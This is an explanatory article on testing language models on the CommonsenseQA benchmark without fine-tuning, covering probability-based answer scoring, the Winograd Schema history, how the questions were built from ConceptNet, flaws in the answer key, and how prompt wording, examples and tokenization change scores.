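# Testing language models on CommonsenseQA without fine-tuning

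## How a model trained only to predict text can answer a question

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the web, to predict what comes next. Researchers often test what a model has learned from this writing with multiple-choice questions, and one of the usual tests is CommonsenseQA, a set of about 12,000 five-option questions on everyday knowledge. A tester can get the model's choice without having it write an answer, by putting each option after the question and taking the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This works even with a model that nobody has trained to answer questions.

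### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of training

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. Roughly speaking, it keeps frequent words whole and breaks rare ones into parts. Given any text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She locked the door and put the key in her", a decent model gives "pocket" a high probability and "volcano" almost none.

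The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token after the ones before it. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". If the model gives "suit" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "case" a probability of 0.5, the whole word has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Over a long text such products become too small for a computer to handle accurately, so testers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of "suit" is about −3.9, that of "case" about −0.7, and that of the word about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more probable the text.

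Training on raw text in this way is called pretraining. GPT-2 was pretrained only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning a model for CommonsenseQA would mean training it on thousands of the questions with their correct answers.

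A base model has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. If the prompt (the user's text) is "Which is heavier, a brick or a feather?", a base model may well continue with another riddle, because such questions often come in lists on the web. An instruction-tuned model has had extra training on requests and good replies, often guided by people's ratings of its answers, and will most likely continue with "A brick." *No fine-tuning* here means no training on the test's own task, so an instruction-tuned model can also take the test. Its score will reflect the extra training, however, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that training on human feedback particularly improves performance on prompts without examples.

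A zero-shot prompt gives the task without any solved examples, as in "Translate into French: cheese". A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples first, as in "sea = mer, bread = pain, cheese =", and the model continues the pattern. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights. Older papers use these terms more loosely. Radford and colleagues describe all their GPT-2 tests as zero-shot, though their translation prompts included example pairs, which most people would now call few-shot. Comparing a score from 2019 with a later one therefore requires checking the prompts themselves.

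### The trophy and the suitcase

The practice of answering questions by comparing probabilities owes a good deal to a short paper from Google. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, took on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to, and the best-known item goes like this:

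> The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," people easily see that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Because changing one word changes the answer, the example was meant to prevent a system from succeeding by using only the position of the nouns or a general association between trophies and suitcases.

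Trinh and Le replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and used a language model to find which of the two sentences was more probable. They measured this in two ways. Full scoring takes the probability of the entire sentence. Partial scoring takes only the probability of the words after the candidate ("is too big"), given everything up to and including the candidate.

Full and partial scoring can give different answers because full scoring includes the probability of the candidate itself, given the words before it, and partial scoring leaves it out. The probability of those earlier words doesn't affect the comparison, since they are the same in both versions of the sentence. The example below uses invented numbers.

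| Candidate | Probability of the candidate after "…because" | Probability of "is too big" after the candidate (partial score) | Product of the two (full score, leaving out the shared opening) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| the suitcase | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

Partial scoring favors the trophy by four to one. Full scoring picks the suitcase, only because "the suitcase" was the likelier phrase to begin with. Trinh and Le found the same failure in their results, where a rare word such as "trophy" started with such a low probability that the rest of the sentence could not make up for it. Partial scoring corrected 64 of the 102 Winograd questions that one of their models got wrong under full scoring.

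Trinh and Le's test set had 273 questions with two candidates each, so guessing gives 50%. The previous best system, which combined a neural network trained on labelled examples with hand-built knowledge bases, had reached 52.8%. Trinh and Le trained their models without any labelled pronoun questions. A single word-level model got 53.8% with full scoring and 56.4% with partial scoring. Combining the probabilities of ten models gave 61.5%, and combining fourteen gave 63.7%.

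A score of 63.7% on 273 questions is 174 right answers, against 144 for the older system, and the standard error is about three percentage points. So the gain over guessing is real, but many of the smaller differences could be luck. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) warned in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that the best of ten classifiers that guess at random has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55% on a set this small.

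The text that the models trained on mattered at least as much as the scoring rule. Trinh and Le searched a huge web crawl for the documents that shared the most word sequences with the test questions, and trained on the top 0.1%. These were nearly a million documents, largely stories with long chains of events and many pronouns. One word-level model trained on this corpus got 62.6% of the questions right, three questions fewer than the fourteen-model ensemble, which got 63.7%. The selection used the questions but not the answers, so the models had no direct supervision. But because the training text was chosen using the test questions, the ensemble's score is a slightly less pure measure of what a model learns from ordinary text. Training on a variety of text also helped, as ten models spread over several corpora did better than ten models trained on the story corpus alone.

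### Saba's objections

Within months, Saba (2018) published a critical commentary, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, which raised three objections, ordered from what he considered least to most serious.

Saba first noted that a person's answer stays the same if "trophy" is replaced with "ball" or "laptop", or "suitcase" with "bag". He argued that a model with no explicit hierarchy of types (a laptop is a physical object, a bag is a container) would have to learn each combination separately, and he counted more than 40 million of them for this one sentence pattern.

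Saba's point had some merit. When Trichelair and colleagues swapped the two candidates in the 131 sentences that still make sense after the swap, the fourteen-model ensemble's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 53.4%. The ensemble was apparently responding to the particular names and nouns as much as to the situation. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, tested Saba's point more directly by substituting synonyms and new names. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, fell from 69.8% to 57.5%, while people's fell only from 97.9% to 96.1%.

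But the same experiment contradicts the claim about millions of combinations. A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on about 41,000 similar sentences scored 88.4% on the original questions and 89.1% on the reworded ones. That is a lot of examples by human standards, but about a thousandth of what Saba thought necessary. Fine-tuning differs from learning from raw text, so for base models the better evidence against the claim is that larger models later did well on thousands of new sentences with many different nouns.

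Saba's second objection concerns function words. He claimed that "is too big" has nearly the same probability after "…doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy" as it does when "although" replaces "because", and that the method therefore cannot detect a change that reverses the meaning. He gave no measurements. The two probabilities can differ, since the model computes each one from all the preceding words, including "because" or "although". Whether a given model distinguishes them enough has to be tested, and early models often responded too little to small changes. Abdou and colleagues found that BERT, another pretrained model, could strongly favour the same candidate in both halves of a Winograd pair, even though the one word that differs between them changes the correct answer. This supports Saba only indirectly at best, because their rewordings never exchange one connective for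 another.

The objection he ranked as the most serious is about referents that the text never mentions. In his example, Dave tells the whole school that he wants to become a guitarist, "because he thinks it is a great sounding instrument". "It" is the guitar, but the word "guitar" does not occur in the sentence, so a method that replaces the pronoun with candidates from the sentence cannot find the answer. This seems a fair criticism of that method, but a language model can give a probability to any string, including "the guitar", once someone supplies it. A multiple-choice question lists the candidates, so it does not test whether a model can come up with the right one unaided. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concede that the Winograd questions have the same limitation, since their candidates always appear in the text. Two of them, Ernest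 Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to build the challenge, and by 2022 they had come to think it a mistake to assume that a system needs common sense to resolve the pronouns.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the spread of prompting

Trinh and Le had built a procedure for one kind of question, and Radford and colleagues made the idea general. They reasoned that text on the web is full of tasks that somebody has already carried out. For example, an article quotes a French sentence and then translates it, or a page asks a question and answers it. They argued that a model that predicts such text well enough has to become able to do the tasks, at least to some degree, and that the right prompt should bring the ability out. To get a summary from GPT-2, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. When they left this hint out, the score fell by 6.4 points on the usual measure. The summaries were barely better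 than three random sentences from the article, but people were impressed that they worked at all.

GPT-2 answered 70.7% of the Winograd questions correctly with Trinh and Le's method, using a single model and training text that was not chosen to suit the test. Radford and colleagues searched the training text for the questions and found eight with a genuine overlap. The surrounding text gave away the answer in only one case. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), written for a wider public, reported surprising results on other tasks, including question answering and translation. OpenAI got these results without fine-tuning, "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way", though specialized systems still did better.

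GPT-3 made this kind of testing routine. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and tested it on over two dozen datasets without fine-tuning. They reported results with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the possible completions. GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot on the Winograd questions, and adding examples hardly changed that. On WinoGrande, a much larger and harder set of similar sentences, its accuracy rose from 70.2% zero-shot to 77.7% few-shot, close to the 79% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Across their benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster.

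Testing a model without fine-tuning is appealing partly because nobody has to collect thousands of labelled examples for each new task. People also thought the scores were better evidence of what a model had learned from ordinary text. A fine-tuned model may do well because its training questions and the test questions share quirks, such as a style of wording that goes with right answers, and Brown and colleagues gave this as a reason to distrust fine-tuned results. A base model that has never trained on the task cannot have learned the quirks of the task's training set, so if it beats chance, it must be using something from ordinary text. This inference holds as long as the test questions are not in that text, which is hard to guarantee. Trinh and Le had to remove some pronoun questions that turned up in their web crawl. Brown and colleagues tried to filter out all their test sets, but a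 bug let some overlaps through, and by the time they found it they could not afford to train the model again. They marked their Winograd scores with an asterisk, though they judged the effect to be small.

In the trophy sentence, partial scoring scores the same words, "is too big", for both candidates, so it removes the effect of how common each candidate's own words are. In CommonsenseQA the answer comes last, so the score falls on the answer's own words and depends partly on how common they are. Testers mainly use two formats to compare the answers. In the cloze format, the prompt holds only the question, and the tester scores each answer text as a continuation, such as "cupboard" after "Where would you look for a spare blanket? Answer:". In the letter format, the prompt also lists the five options with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to E.

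## How the CommonsenseQA questions were made and what they measure

In every test format, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the dataset's answer key. The meaning of a score therefore depends on where the key came from and how tempting the four wrong options are. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *COMMONSENSEQA*, wanted questions that people could answer easily without looking anything up, but that a program could not answer by matching words. They paid people to write the questions. To steer the writers away from questions that would be easy for a program, they supplied the right answers and some of the wrong ones in advance, taken from a database called ConceptNet.

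### From ConceptNet to the river questions

ConceptNet is a free collection of everyday facts. It stores each fact as a triple, which consists of two concepts and a named relation between them, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). According to *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020), it grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999. It has since added material from volunteers, experts and online games in which players type word associations.

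Talmor and colleagues began with ConceptNet's 32 million triples. They kept 22 relations, dropping those that are too general, such as RelatedTo, and those that language researchers had already studied heavily, such as IsA (a cat is an animal). They also dropped triples in which either concept was longer than four words or not in English, and triples whose two concepts have almost the same spelling, presumably because an answer that looks like a word in the question is easy to guess. This left 236,208 triples, less than 1% of the original number.

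The next step was to group ConceptNet triples that share a concept and a relation into sets of three. For example, "river" has the relation AtLocation to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", so these triples form one set. "River" is the question concept and the other three are the answer concepts. This produced about 43,000 sets, far more than the project needed.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then saw the sets one at a time. They saw the question concept and the three answer concepts but not the relation. For each set a worker wrote three questions that all mentioned the question concept. Each question had to have one of the three answer concepts as its answer, and the other two had to be wrong. The instructions told workers to avoid words with a strong link to the answer, for instance "open" when the answer is "door". The river set produced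 these:

| Right answer | What the worker asked | Distractors the worker added |
|---|---|---|
| waterfall | at what spot on a river an upright cup would fill up in sunny weather | pebble, mountain |
| bridge | "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" | stream, bottom |
| valley | where a person is who has wet feet and a dry body while crossing the river | bank, island |

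Each question also lists the other two answer concepts as distractors, so the wrong options for the bridge question include "waterfall" and "valley". All three concepts are associated with rivers, so knowing that bridges and rivers go together does not help. The words "water falling" in the bridge question suggest "waterfall", so a reader has to know that someone standing at a waterfall gets wet and someone on a bridge usually doesn't.

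The valley question is weaker because nothing about a valley explains wet feet and a dry body. Readers reach the answer by elimination, since a bridge would keep the feet dry, a waterfall would soak the whole body, and a person on the bank or an island is not crossing. The question feels forced because its writer had to come up with one whose answer was "valley".

The last column of the table lists the two extra distractors that bring each question up to five options. The worker chose one from the ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to "river" and made up the other. Talmor and colleagues encouraged wrong answers that seem related to the question but are easy for a person to dismiss.

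Two workers from a separate group then checked each question, and each either picked an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. A question was kept if at least one of them picked the intended answer. This removed 15% of the questions, but the rule is lenient. A question passes 75% of the time if half of all people would choose the intended answer. Even a question so unclear that both checkers guess among the five options passes 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If both checkers had been required to pick the intended answer, those pass rates would have been 25% and 4%.

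Talmor and colleagues excluded any worker who had fewer than 75% of their questions pass. Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 were kept. The final set cost about $4,000, or 33 cents per question.

### Why random distractors fail

Drawing the wrong options at random from ConceptNet would have been much simpler, but it would have made the questions easier for a language model. Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, on the questions, and it got 55.9% right. When they replaced the hard distractors with random concepts, its accuracy was 92.3%, higher than the 88.9% that people scored on the real questions.

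If the wrong options are chosen at random, a question about a river might offer "bridge", "trumpet", "tax form", "eyelid" and "Tuesday". A model that has learned which words occur together will choose "bridge" without using the rest of the question. Much weaker systems also score far higher with random wrong options. One of them represents the question and each answer as an average of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. It ignores word order, yet its score rose from 31.5% to 74.8%. Most of CommonsenseQA's difficulty therefore comes from the wrong options, and changing them can affect a score more than changing the model.

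### What the questions are about

Nearly half of the questions began as a triple about where something is found.

| ConceptNet relation | Share of questions | Example, with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 47.3% | "Where would I not want a fox?" (hen house) |
| Causes | 17.3% | "What is the hopeful result of going to see a play?" (being entertained) |
| CapableOf | 9.4% | "Why would a person put flowers in a room with dirty gym socks?" (smell good) |
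| Antonym | 8.5% | what kind of seat might make up for a very bad flight (first class) |
| HasSubevent, HasPrerequisite and four more | 13.5% | what to do before a tilted drink spills (open mouth) |
| The twelve remaining relations | about 4% | |

The ConceptNet relation behind a question gives only a rough idea of what the question is about, because the writers never saw the relation and often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about a social convention.

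Talmor and colleagues labeled 100 questions from the development set with the kinds of knowledge a person would use to answer them. Spatial knowledge came up in 41 questions, cause and effect in 23, parts of things in 23, purpose in 18, membership of a larger class in 17, social convention in 15, activities in 8, definitions in 6 and preconditions in 3. A question could need more than one kind, and the average was 1.75. The labels are the researchers' own judgments, but the general pattern agrees with the relations in the table. The labels don't measure how much reasoning the questions need beyond recalling such facts.

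Ten of the 122 writers wrote more than 85% of the 12,000 questions, an average of over 1,000 each, so the benchmark partly reflects what ten people thought of when they saw words like "lizard" and "corner shop". The same ten wrote most of the training questions and most of the test questions, so the two sets share the kind of quirks that made Brown and colleagues distrust fine-tuned results.

The questions average about 13 words. Only 44% begin with a question word such as "where" or "what", and many have it in the middle or at the end, as in "If someone laughs after surprising them they have a good sense of what?" About 7% set up a hypothetical situation with "if", and 5% use a person's first name to tell a small story. The answers average 1.5 words, but 44% have more than one word. This complicates scoring answers by their probability, since every extra word lowers an answer's probability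 whether or not the answer is right.

### Splits, versions and the hidden test answers

Talmor and colleagues divided the questions in two ways, each giving training, development and test sets of roughly 80%, 10% and 10%. The random split assigns each question by chance. The question-concept split keeps all questions about the same concept in one set, so if any question about rivers is in the training set, none is in the test set.

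The random split turned out harder than the question-concept split, even though models tested on it have already trained on some of the same concepts. BERT-large got 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the question-concept split, and the trained models scored about five points lower on the random split on average. Talmor and colleagues attribute this to the three questions in each set having different answers. If the waterfall question is in the training set and the bridge question is in the test set, a model that has memorized "river goes with waterfall" will get the bridge question wrong. Models that had not trained on the questions scored about the same on both splits, which fits this explanation. Because it was harder, the random split became the main one, and later work such as *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) used it for that reason.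 Fine-tuned scores from different splits are therefore not directly comparable, but the choice of split matters very little for a base model tested zero-shot.

The 2018 paper counts 12,247 questions, but the set that people download, now at version 1.11, has 12,102. On Hugging Face, where many testers get their datasets, the *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* lists 9,741 training questions, 1,221 development questions (under the name "validation") and 1,140 test questions. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* also lists a discontinued version 1.0, with 9,500 questions and three options each. Guessing gives 33% on that version and 20% on the current one, so a score on version 1.0 can look better than it is.

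Some documentation still mixes up the question counts. Inspect Evals' *CommonsenseQA*, a page from a collection of ready-made tests for language models, gives the paper's total of 12,247 questions but later describes a dataset of 1,140, which is the size of the test set. Testers can't score that set themselves because Talmor and colleagues never published its answers. According to the official page from Tel-Aviv University, people must email their predictions to two of the researchers, who may evaluate them once every two weeks. Most published results therefore use the 1,221 development questions, whose answers are public. Careful researchers report which set they used, and readers can check which file the code loads.

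The leaderboard also stopped accepting systems that use ConceptNet because of how the options were made. The right answer and three of the distractors are ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the question concept. The worker made up the fifth option, which often has no such link. A program that looks up each option in ConceptNet can therefore rule out the worker's distractor without understanding the question, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%. Each record in the downloadable dataset also has a field that names the question concept. This field makes the lookup easier, so a tester should keep it out of the prompt.

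### The human score and the models of 2018

Talmor and colleagues measured human accuracy by having five new workers, who took no qualification test, answer each of 100 randomly chosen questions. Taking the majority answer for each question gave an accuracy of 88.9%. Most papers that compare a model with "human performance" on CommonsenseQA use this number, though it is less reliable than it appears.

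The reported human accuracy of 88.9% comes from majority votes by five people on 100 questions. That percentage is impossible if all 100 questions count once as right or wrong. It would fit 88 right out of 99, or 80 out of 90, so perhaps some questions had no majority. Either way, the margin of error is about six points on each side. A majority vote also tends to be more accurate than one person. If all the questions were equally hard, workers who were each right about 75% of the time would produce a majority that was right 88.9% of the time. But real questions differ in difficulty, and if nearly everyone gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong, individual accuracy could be close to 89%. The typical person's accuracy is probably somewhere in between.

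The best models of 2018 scored far below either figure. After fine-tuning, BERT-large got 55.9% and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, got 45.5%. Older designs without a large pretrained model got between 20% and 34%, and models that had not trained on the questions got between 22% and 29%. Talmor and colleagues also gave a reading system 500 web snippets per question, which they collected by searching Google for the question together with each answer. The system got 32.0%. They suspected that the snippets held little useful information. People seldom write down common knowledge, so there may be no page that explains that bridges keep you dry.

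BERT-large's accuracy was still rising with more training questions, and Talmor and colleagues estimated that it would reach about 75% with 100,000. That many were never needed, because *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reported 89.4% with a Microsoft system that retrieves outside knowledge and attends to it along with the question. The title is fair in the sense that the human sample is too small to distinguish 89.4% from the human accuracy of 88.9%.

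We can learn more about the questions from BERT-large's mistakes than from its average score. Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 development questions into types, and some questions fit more than one type.

| Type of question | Share | Accuracy | Example: right answer against a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface clues point to the answer | 35% | 77.7% | what you have a good sense of if people laugh: humor / laughter |
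| Negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% | where to keep a pillow case that is not in use: drawer / bedroom |
| Factual knowledge | 13% | 38.4% | the number of hours in a day: twenty four / week |
| Options at different levels of detail | 31% | 35.4% | where a well-used toy car would be: child's room / own home |
| Several conditions at once | 23% | 23.8% | what holds a book while traveling: suitcase / library of congress |

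The groups are small (42.8% is three of seven questions), so the order of the middle rows could easily be luck. The gap between 77.7% at the top and 23.8% at the bottom is too big to be luck. Roughly, BERT-large did well when a word in the question suggested the answer. It did badly when only the right answer satisfied both halves of the question and a distractor satisfied one, as the Library of Congress does by storing books.

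The fourth row shows a problem with the questions themselves. A child's room is usually in the child's own home, so a toy car in the room is also in the home. The more specific answer isn't always the correct one, either. Talmor and colleagues' other example of this type is "Where may you be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop?", where the correct answer is "iowa", the larger place, and "town" is the distractor. It is hard to see why Iowa is the better answer. ConceptNet must have supplied it as one of the answer concepts, and the worker had to write a question for it.

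### Testing the answer key

*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) describes a direct test of such questions. The researchers took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from SocialIQA, a similar benchmark about social situations. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each rater saw a question with a single option and rated that option's plausibility on a five-point scale. The researchers collected five ratings per option, 5,000 in total. They also had people answer the questions in the usual way, with all the options in view.

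On 28 of 125 CommonsenseQA questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating differed from the answer key. The researchers examined these questions by hand and found more ambiguity and more options that do not fit the question. Language models were also less accurate on them, and the models' results varied more. Because only 125 questions were sampled, the rate for the whole dataset could be anywhere from about 15% to 30%.

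A question can be faulty even when its answer key is correct. One of the study's examples is "What regions of a town would you have found a dime store?", with the options "commercial building", "old movie", "small neighborhood", "past" and "mall". An old movie and the past are not regions of a town. They look like entries somebody added to ConceptNet as places to find a dime store. If anything, such options make the question easier because they leave fewer plausible answers.

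A model's score should be judged against the accuracy that a model with ordinary human judgment would reach. If we take the ratings literally, that ceiling is 77.6%, the score of a model that always chose the option people rated highest. But the workers in 2018 agreed with the answer key on 88.9% of questions. Some of this difference is noise, because with five ratings on a five-point scale, options are often nearly tied and one rater can change which option comes first. The 2018 workers also answered a different sample of questions.

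## Writing the question as a prompt

CommonsenseQA comes as a file of questions, options and answer letters, without instructions for presenting them to a language model. In the cloze format, the tester joins each option to its question to make one piece of text. The wording used to join them can change a model's accuracy by 20 points or more, and it matters most when the prompt contains no solved examples.

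### One question, four prompts

The table shows four common ways to write one question, with the correct option, "hen house", filled in. The tester writes the same text with "england", "mountains" and the other two options, then compares the probabilities.

| Way of writing | Text for the option "hen house" |
|---|---|
| Option appended to the question | Where would I not want a fox? hen house |
| Labels | Question: Where would I not want a fox? Answer: hen house |
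| Linking phrase | Where would I not want a fox? the answer is: hen house |
| Statement | I would not want a fox in a hen house. |

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the first form to test 22 models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) chose the labels for *OLMES*, their proposed common standard for testing base models. The linking phrase comes from *Surface Form Competition* by Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021).

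The four versions mean the same thing to a person, but a base model's probabilities depend on what tends to follow similar text on the web. After a question with no label, writers usually continue with another question or a full sentence, and seldom with two words in lower case. All five options are therefore improbable, but their probabilities probably aren't all lowered by the same factor, which can change their ranking. "England" can easily start the next sentence of an article and "hen house" can't, so "england" may get the highest probability for reasons unrelated to the question.

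The labels "Question:" and "Answer:" appear together on quiz pages, where a short answer follows. "The answer is:" is also followed by an answer, though often a whole sentence. The statement looks most like ordinary prose, and here it also has the advantage of resembling the saying about a fox in the hen house. But its articles and prepositions have to change with the option, as in "in a hen house", "in England" and "in the mountains". If the tester writes "in a" every time, "england" scores lower because the phrase is ungrammatical.

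### The language model of 2018

Talmor and colleagues tried the first and last of these forms when they published the dataset. They used a language model from 2016, trained on about a billion words. With each option appended to the question, it got 25.3% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

For the second attempt, they grouped the questions by their first two words and chose five common openings, such as "what is", which covered 35% of the development set. They rewrote those questions as statements, so "What is usually next to a door?" with the option "wall" became "Wall is usually next to a door". They still appended the option to the remaining questions. Accuracy rose to 26.1%, but the gain was only about ten correct answers on a test set of roughly 1,200 questions and could easily be luck.

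The low scores were probably due more to the model than to the wording. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the hard distractors with random ones, the model still scored only 37.4% with appended options and 39.6% with the statements.

### Turning questions into statements

The same idea worked far better with a stronger model. *Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering with Cloze Translation and Consistency Optimization* (Dou and Peng, 2022) used ALBERT, a masked model like BERT and RoBERTa. Masked models learn by predicting missing words from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 and its successors predict each word only from the words before it. When Dou and Peng simply appended each option to the question, ALBERT got 31.1% of the development questions right.

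Dou and Peng turned every question into a sentence with a blank, put each option in the blank, and chose the option that gave the sentence's words the highest average log-probability. They compared four ways of producing the sentences and checked 100 rewritten questions from each by hand.

| Method | How it makes the sentence | Good rewrites out of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | A parser finds the parts of the question, and fixed rules reorder them and replace the question word with a blank | 86 | 50.9% |
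| Unsupervised rewriter | A neural network that learned from Wikipedia statements with gaps and from web questions, with no matched pairs | 52 | 43.5% |
| Supervised rewriter | BART, a text-generating model, after fine-tuning on matched pairs | 87 | 51.6% |
| Supervised tagger | A grammar-correction model that marks each word to keep, delete or change, after training on the same pairs | 86 | 50.9% |

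The grammar rules replace "where" with "at ___", "why" with "because ___", and "how" with "by ___". The fox question would become "I would not want a fox at ___". The rules fail on complicated questions. For example, they turned a question about where a fire extinguisher is a good idea but not required into "But is a good idea not required to have a fire extinguisher at ___".

One person spent about 40 hours writing the matched pairs for the two supervised methods, but those methods did no better than the rules, which need no training data. All three gained about 20 points over appending the option to the question. The unsupervised rewriter gained less, mostly because it put the blank in the wrong place in 32 of the 100 sentences.

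Since the methods make different mistakes, Dou and Peng combined the three better ones. Adding up the probabilities that ALBERT gave each option across the three sentences raised accuracy to 54.6%. They then treated the option with the highest total as correct for each of 8,500 CommonsenseQA training questions, without looking at the answer key. They fine-tuned ALBERT to make that option more probable in every version of the sentence and the others less probable. This consistency training raised accuracy to 64.1%. Most of the figures were two to three points lower on a second set of 1,241 questions held out from the original training set.

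Dou and Peng call the 64.1% zero-shot because the training used no correct answers. But the training did change the model's weights, using thousands of questions by the same writers as the test questions. ALBERT may have learned what right answers in this dataset tend to look like, as well as how to ignore the wording. The 50.9% from the grammar rules is fairer to compare with an unmodified model's score.

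### Predicting the question from the answer

The usual method measures how well the question predicts the answer. Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, instead measured how well each answer predicts the question. They wrote the question and each option in one line with the labels "Q:" and "A:", masked one word of the question, and had RoBERTa estimate the probability of that word from the rest of the line, including the option. They repeated this for each word of the question, added the log-probabilities, and chose the option with the highest total. For example, a masked "fox" should be more probable when the answer is "hen house" than when it is "england".

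The scored words are the same for all five options, so it no longer matters that some options are longer or rarer than others. Trinh and Le's partial scoring worked for the same reason. Tamborrino and colleagues tested the method on 611 questions, half of the development set:

| What RoBERTa had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 37.4% |
| The words of the question, one at a time | 47.8% |
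| Also runs of two question words | 53.2% |
| Also runs of three | 53.7% |
| Also runs of four | 56.1% |
| Also runs of five | 55.2% |

Masking longer runs of words probably helps because a single missing word can often be guessed from its neighbours, whatever the answer is. In "without getting wet", for example, "getting" is easy to guess. The standard error is about two points, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain, and the best of several settings tested on the same questions will look slightly better than it is. These effects are too small to explain the 10-point gain from scoring the question.

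The drawback is computing time. A 13-word question with five options needs 65 predictions if the model handles one word at a time, and 230 if it also handles runs of two to four words.

### What solved examples add

In a few-shot cloze prompt, each solved question ends with the text of its right answer. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such examples on the 1,221 development questions. Their zero-shot prompt was only the question followed by the option being scored. They divided each option's log-probability by the number of tokens in the option, and averaged the few-shot results over five random sets of examples. The table gives the accuracy of five base models from Meta (Llama), Mistral and Alibaba (Qwen). The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

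| Base model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.2% | 47.7% | 55.5% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 47.2% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.4% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.7% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

A single example raised Qwen3-14B's score from 30.7% to 70.6%. One question and answer can't teach a model facts such as where people keep staplers, so the model must already have had the knowledge. It scores 86.7% with no examples when the prompt lists the options with letters. The example mainly shows the model that the text is a question followed by a short answer in lower case.

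The bare question without examples also hides most of the difference between models. Qwen3-14B scored only three points above Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a twentieth of its size, but 19 points above it when the prompt included one example. A zero-shot cloze score with this prompt is therefore a poor way to compare models' knowledge.

The larger models get most of their improvement from the first example, and going from five examples to ten adds one to three points for the models in the table. Gu and colleagues chose five, reasoning that more examples rarely make a meaningful difference and take more computing time.

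The choice of examples also matters. Holtzman and colleagues drew five random sets of four CommonsenseQA examples, and the standard deviation between sets was mostly between one and two and a half points. A two-point gap between two models therefore means little if they were given different examples. Gu and colleagues instead choose their five examples by hand from the training set, to exclude faulty questions and avoid unbalanced answers such as four As and one B. The cloze format doesn't use letters, but a similar worry seems reasonable there, since five examples whose answers are all places might bias a model toward places.

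Both groups report scores with five examples and with log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the rest of the setup matters. Gu and colleagues got 73.5% for Llama 3 8B and 74.4% for Mistral 7B, while Lee and colleagues got 70.8% and 70.9% with slightly later versions. The labels, the hand-picked examples or the model versions could each account for the roughly three-point gap.

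### Spaces, start tokens and separators

Spaces also affect the tokens. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so "hen" with a space in front is a different token from "hen" without one. The prompt should end right after "Answer:", and each option should begin with the space. If the prompt ends with the space, the option starts with a token that rarely follows a separate space token in the training text, so the option's probability will probably drop. Lee and colleagues put the space with the option, and Gu and colleagues count it as part of the answer's length.

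Some developers also begin every training document with a special token that marks the start of a text. Gu and colleagues add it for models that need it, such as Google's Gemma. Without it, the model scores a kind of input it rarely or never saw in training. Some software adds the token automatically, so a tester should print the final list of tokens and check that the token appears exactly once.

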